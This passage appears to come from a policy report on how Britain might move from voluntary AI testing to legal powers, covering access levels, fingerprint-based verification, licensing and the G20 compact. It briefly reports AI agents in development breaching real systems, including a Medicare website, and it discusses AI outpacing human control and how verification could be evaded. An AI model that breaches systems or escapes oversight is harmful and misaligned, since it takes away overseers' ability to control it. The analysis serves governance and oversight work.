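The comparison with 1833 is imperfect because the factory inspectors had legal powers that the Institute lacks. They could enter a mill while it was working, question people on oath, make binding rules and impose fines. Parliament took away their powers as magistrates in 1844, but they could still enter mills and prosecute. The Institute has more than 100 technical specialists for a handful of leading developers, so it is far better staffed than the early inspectorate, but it cannot examine a closed model before release without an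 invitation. The history suggests that Britain needed both the law and the inspectors, and Narayan did not claim otherwise.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs published on 18 November, points out that most firms developing the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. The main exception is Google DeepMind, which is based in London, though its parent company is American.

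### The Institute's paper on best practice

A few hours after the speech, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), its view of what developers should do differently. The Institute says that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their systems, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development.

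The second problem is awkward for the Institute because its best-known work is testing models shortly before release, and developers use their own models long before then. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. The OpenAI model that got into the Medicare website was experimental, so even a perfect test on the day before launch would have come too late to prevent that breach.

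The Institute asks for new technical practices and controls that apply during training and evaluation as well as at launch. It wants to develop them with the companies and CAISSI, and it hopes the resulting best practice will later inform formal standards. It says it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

This partly just describes the Institute's position, since a research body cannot mandate anything. It was probably also tactful, because the paper came out a day after the news that Washington had dropped its objection to British testing, and the Institute needed the companies' engineers to help write the standards. But voluntary practice can later become binding without the Institute asking for it. Once an industry has agreed on how to contain an agent during training, a minister can copy the standard into law, a government department can put it in a contract,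 and a court can ask why a company ignored it.

Placing outside assessors inside the companies would address risks during development. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper by Jacob Charnock and co-authors published in September, proposes giving them access similar to an employee's, including to internal systems, staff and documents. It recommends that they first assess how a company monitors its own agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned. The assessors would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. By the time the paper came out, the chief executives of frontier companies had committed to hosting such assessments.

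An assessor inside a company would have a good chance of noticing something like Google's accidental training penalty, but the company can still control what the public learns. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, told Burnham on 30 November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Some redactions may protect real security secrets, but readers can't tell which.

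### AI verification

A tester who examines a model in November has to trust the developer to give customers the same model, with the same safeguards, in December. Narayan has promised to explore AI verification, which would replace some of that trust with checks that the developer cannot easily fake.

One such check starts with a fingerprint, a short number calculated from all of a model's parameters. If the developer alters even one parameter, the fingerprint changes. The Institute could record the fingerprint of the model it tested. Later, a secure part of the chip that runs the model for customers would calculate the fingerprint again and sign the result with a secret key that nobody can extract from the chip. If the two fingerprints match, customers are using the tested model. A match does not establish that the model is safe, or that the developer kept the same filters around it, unless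 the check also covers the filters.

Claims about training are harder to check. A developer could save fingerprints of the model at regular intervals, along with a record of the data and settings used between them. An inspector would then pick some intervals at random and repeat that part of the training. If the developer had falsified a share *f* of the intervals, an inspector who checked *k* intervals would catch at least one falsified interval with a probability of roughly 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 5% falsified and 60 checked, that is about 95%. Repeating the whole training run would be far too expensive, but even these partial checks require access to the data and a lot of computing power. A developer could also leave a second training run out of the records, so the inspector would need some way to account for all the company's chips.

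Britain has skills that could make a chip's signed statements harder to forge. Arm, in Cambridge, designs the processor architecture in most of the world's phones, including features that isolate secure parts of a chip. Researchers at the University of Cambridge helped develop CHERI, a way of building processors that limits which parts of memory each program can access. But Britain does not make the leading AI chips, so its designs would matter only if Nvidia and other chipmakers adopted them. AI developers would also have to agree to the checks, or a law would have to require the checks.

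### The case for cooperation without compulsion

Voluntary testing has produced results that a new regulator would struggle to match in its first three years. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Companies have given the Institute models without cyber safeguards and let it read the models' reasoning. Engineers may well speak more freely to a research partner than to an official who could fine them.

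Voluntary testing is also more flexible, because the Institute could change its tests within weeks. A law written in early 2025 would probably have concentrated on chatbots that answer dangerous questions, and might have included little about agents that attack strangers.

The business committee accepts that the Institute's work is invaluable but says cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The loss of access in September is a clear example of the first problem. The third may matter most, because a developer is least likely to cooperate when testers think it should not sell a model.

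Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the Institute to prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier companies. Some of its work already does, since it can test open-weight models without anyone's permission and other organisations use its testing tools. This work would still give it a role if its access to closed models failed again, but it could no longer warn the government about the strongest of those models before criminals could use them.

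### A duty to submit models

The mildest legal requirement would be for developers to let the Institute test a frontier model before releasing it in Britain. Developers would know in advance what they had to provide, and a competitor could not get to market sooner by refusing to cooperate. The lack of a legal power over access is second on the committee's list of ten gaps in British policy.

Microsoft, which would have to comply, also supports mandatory testing. In *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, the company argues that governments should test the most advanced models before release and that "it is time to make that testing mandatory". It argues that such models may have new capabilities with poorly understood risks, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. Microsoft can afford to comply more easily than a start-up can, so its position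 partly serves its own interests. Its support still weakens the claim that the whole industry would see mandatory testing as hostile.

Much would depend on how a British law defined "submit". If the law were badly written, a developer could comply by handing over the public version of a model two days before launch. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. It also notes that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

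RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends a shared vocabulary for levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers can only send the model requests and read its answers. White-box access lets them examine its parameters and internal activity, and grey-box access falls in between. A law could specify the level of access for each kind of test and set a minimum number of days.

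Even a well-written legal duty would not have covered some of the cases that worried ministers in 2026, because it would apply only when a company released a model in Britain.

| Case | Would the duty have applied? |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Probably not, because only American organisations could use it at launch |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Yes, if British customers could use them from launch |
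| The OpenAI model in the Medicare breach | No, because it was experimental |
| GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model | Yes on paper, but Britain could hardly enforce it |

This law would therefore probably not have covered the model that caused the diplomatic trouble in September. The duty would be more useful for ordinary commercial releases, where a company has British sales to lose.

Ministers could get part of the same effect through public contracts. One model for AI security from RAND, an American research organisation, is a programme in which the government authorises developers to supply federal agencies. Britain could likewise refuse to buy from a company that had not let the Institute test its models. This would not require regulating the whole market, but the pressure on a company would depend on how much it wanted British government business.

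### Licences and the power to block a release

Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before releasing a frontier model. A narrower version would let companies release models by default but give a minister or regulator the power to block a release. Both would address the weakest part of Narayan's October package, his unenforceable request that developers not release systems they cannot control.

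The gaps listed by the business committee include the absence of evidence of safety before release and of a power to restrict or halt deployment. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had taken a similar position in September. According to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, it wanted a new oversight body with enforcement powers to regulate the entire AI supply chain. The Joint Committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), also covers discrimination, privacy and people's right to a remedy, so its regulator would have a much wider remit than the Institute. The government's response was due by 14 November but had not appeared by 17 November.

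The best argument for a power to block releases is that some harms cannot be undone, such as those from an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The developer also gains the revenue from a release while other people bear most of the risk, so it will tend to accept too much risk.

But the science may not be good enough to support such decisions. Suppose one new model in 20 is too dangerous to release, and the tests flag 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, the regulator would block four dangerous ones and 19 safe ones, so about five in six of the blocked models would be safe. This might still be worthwhile if a false alarm costs a developer a few weeks of sales and a missed danger could kill many people. It would not be if the regulator blocked models for months, or if companies released them everywhere except Britain, because criminals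 in Britain could probably still get access to them.

Giving the power to the Institute's own testers would also change the Institute. Developers would have a reason to contest every finding and to show the testers as little as the law allowed. A separate regulator could make the decision using the Institute's evidence. This would protect the scientists' working relationships with developers to some extent, although developers would still know that the evidence went to the regulator.

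The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* is more cautious. It accepts that Britain may eventually need a regulator for frontier AI, but notes that there is debate about whether to create one soon or leave it to a later bill, because safety standards and the science of AI risk are still immature. Waiting for the science is reasonable when mistakes are easy to correct, but it is harder to defend for open-weight releases, where a mistake cannot be undone.

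### A ban on superintelligence

Some campaigners think testing and licensing both come too late. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and there was strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, were among the signatories.

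One argument for regulating AI before release is that a system able to escape human control may do so while its developer is still training or testing it. A regulator that acts only at release would then be too late. The events of 2026 give this some support, since agents in development reached real systems several times. However, those agents were far from superintelligent, and people stopped them.

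A ban would need a workable definition, and official language has made that harder. The US government now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", and Narayan spoke of entering the age of superintelligence. A legal limit would have to refer to something inspectors can measure, such as the computing power used in training or whether a system can carry out AI research without people. Either threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and developers would have a strong incentive to stay just below it.

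A British ban on superintelligence would achieve little on its own. It could stop Google DeepMind from doing some work in London, but Google could move that work to California. An international ban would need verification that rivals trusted, because each country would fear that the others were cheating. Microsoft, one of the largest investors in AI, does not call for a ban but wants an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off limits.

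### What compulsion might cost

Ministers have reason to hesitate before legislating, because companies could respond by releasing their models late in Britain or not at all, or by building laboratories and data centres elsewhere. Britain accounts for only about 3% of the world economy, so a developer could give up its British sales for a few months without much harm to its business.

Legal powers could also make testing worse. A company that wants to help the Institute can now do so early and generously, but under compulsion it might provide only what the law required, on the last permitted day. The US government could also object, since CAISSI's duties include resisting foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. If the White House told a company to withhold a model and British law required the company to submit it, the company would very likely obey the White House and delay the British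 release.

Some of these arguments have good replies. Britain had not compelled any developer when it lost access in September, so restraint did not protect that access. The EU has rules for the same companies, and California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI. Maheshwari and colleagues explain that these laws and the EU's code require developers to make and carry out plans for managing the risks of using models internally. A British duty modelled on existing rules would add fairly little to a company's costs. The Tony Blair Institute recommends this kind of consistency with the United States and the EU, as far as geopolitics allows.

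On investment, the business committee argues that people and companies will not adopt AI they do not trust. It cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, though the low end of the range is about £12 billion. The committee also thinks Britain could sell its testing expertise abroad. Sensible rules could plausibly increase trust, but the committee's figures are for the benefits of AI, not of regulation, so they don't show how much investment a particular law would attract or drive away.

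Britain would have a stronger position if it acted with other countries, because a developer can ignore one medium-sized market much more easily than several with the same requirement. Few other governments could run the tests themselves, but Burnham has offered them the Institute's expertise, which could make a shared requirement practical.

### Why "voluntary" works differently in Washington

The Trump administration prefers voluntary agreements with companies to binding laws. The main one is September's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which apparently lets companies choose their own auditors. Testing before release under the president's June order is also voluntary.

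The Default State, a newsletter on technology policy, argues that the word "voluntary" reassures developers that no licensing system is coming, while Washington still gets an organised way to see the strongest models and influence their release. For large American companies, the newsletter adds, voluntary "is not the same as optional in practice".

This seems right, and it is the main reason Britain cannot simply copy the American approach. The US government is a major customer of these companies and controls what they may export. In June it had Anthropic switch off two models. A request from the White House therefore carries an implied threat that one from Narayan does not. Voluntary cooperation gives the US government much of what a law would, while the British government gets what the companies and Washington are willing to allow.

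American opinion is also more divided than the administration's policy suggests. In August the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed binding federal rules in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). A regulator would set minimum safety standards based on industry practice, government analysis and independent research, and could never lower them. States could set stricter ones, and the system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date is a sensible response to the fear that a law will outlast the technology it was written for, and Britain could use one whatever Congress does.

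### The letter of 29 November

At the end of November, the Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, made the argument over legal powers more urgent with a four-page letter to the prime minister. They warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this might go. One possibility was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

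They concluded that on the current course, AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, potentially causing significant harm. They wrote that they "remain highly uncertain" about this.

Burnham read both passages aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, and published the letter that afternoon. He told the MPs that recursive self-improvement appeared to have come "a lot closer in recent months", and said in the press release that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". That wording is stronger than the quoted conclusion, which gives a direction and a possible consequence but no date. His other sources included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whom he had spoken to the previous Saturday. He said that some people in the companies were worried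 and thought intervention was needed.

He also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. This is evidence that people are misusing AI, but it has little bearing on whether AI will escape human control, which was the subject of the passages he had just read.

The Prime Minister's Office announced a cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham as chair, and four "guardrails" for other countries to agree on:

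- people can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong, and step in;
- developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves the public good, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Burnham suggested to the MPs that the experts might work inside the laboratories, as GovAI had proposed. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with independent evaluation. The announcement did not require companies to accept that help or create any new power over model releases.

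The government's response was weaker than the warning. De Zoete and Burnikell were worried about what happens inside companies while they build their next models, which is where the government has the least access. A request for transparency may produce useful information from a company that already shares the worry, but it will get much less from one that is afraid of falling behind. Burnham argues that a British law could not solve the problem either, because most of the work is happening in other countries, so he is putting most of his effort into the G20.

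### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, based on the four guardrails, during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the handover meeting in Miami. The October paper on best practice was an early step in that work, which Burnham promised at the United Nations in September.

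The G20's main advantage for this purpose is that it includes both the United States and China, where nearly all frontier developers are based. But the group works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so either country could weaken the text or ignore it afterwards. Members will probably agree more easily to report incidents than to let foreign experts into their companies' laboratories, since a report reveals much less.

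LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that by 4 December Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had signed a separate set of promises, the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the ten principles after the King's meeting in September. They commit the companies to a "human-centred approach" to AI. Signing requires little of a company, but public promises can still be useful because MPs can quote them back to its executives. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had already questioned staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on 13 October, as it reported in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety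 gave evidence just before them.

The committee wants stronger commitments than a compact. It has asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety in 2027, which would bind the countries that ratified it. Treaties usually take years to negotiate, and the committee recommended domestic laws in the meantime, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It also said that a government answerable to Parliament must decide what level of risk is acceptable.
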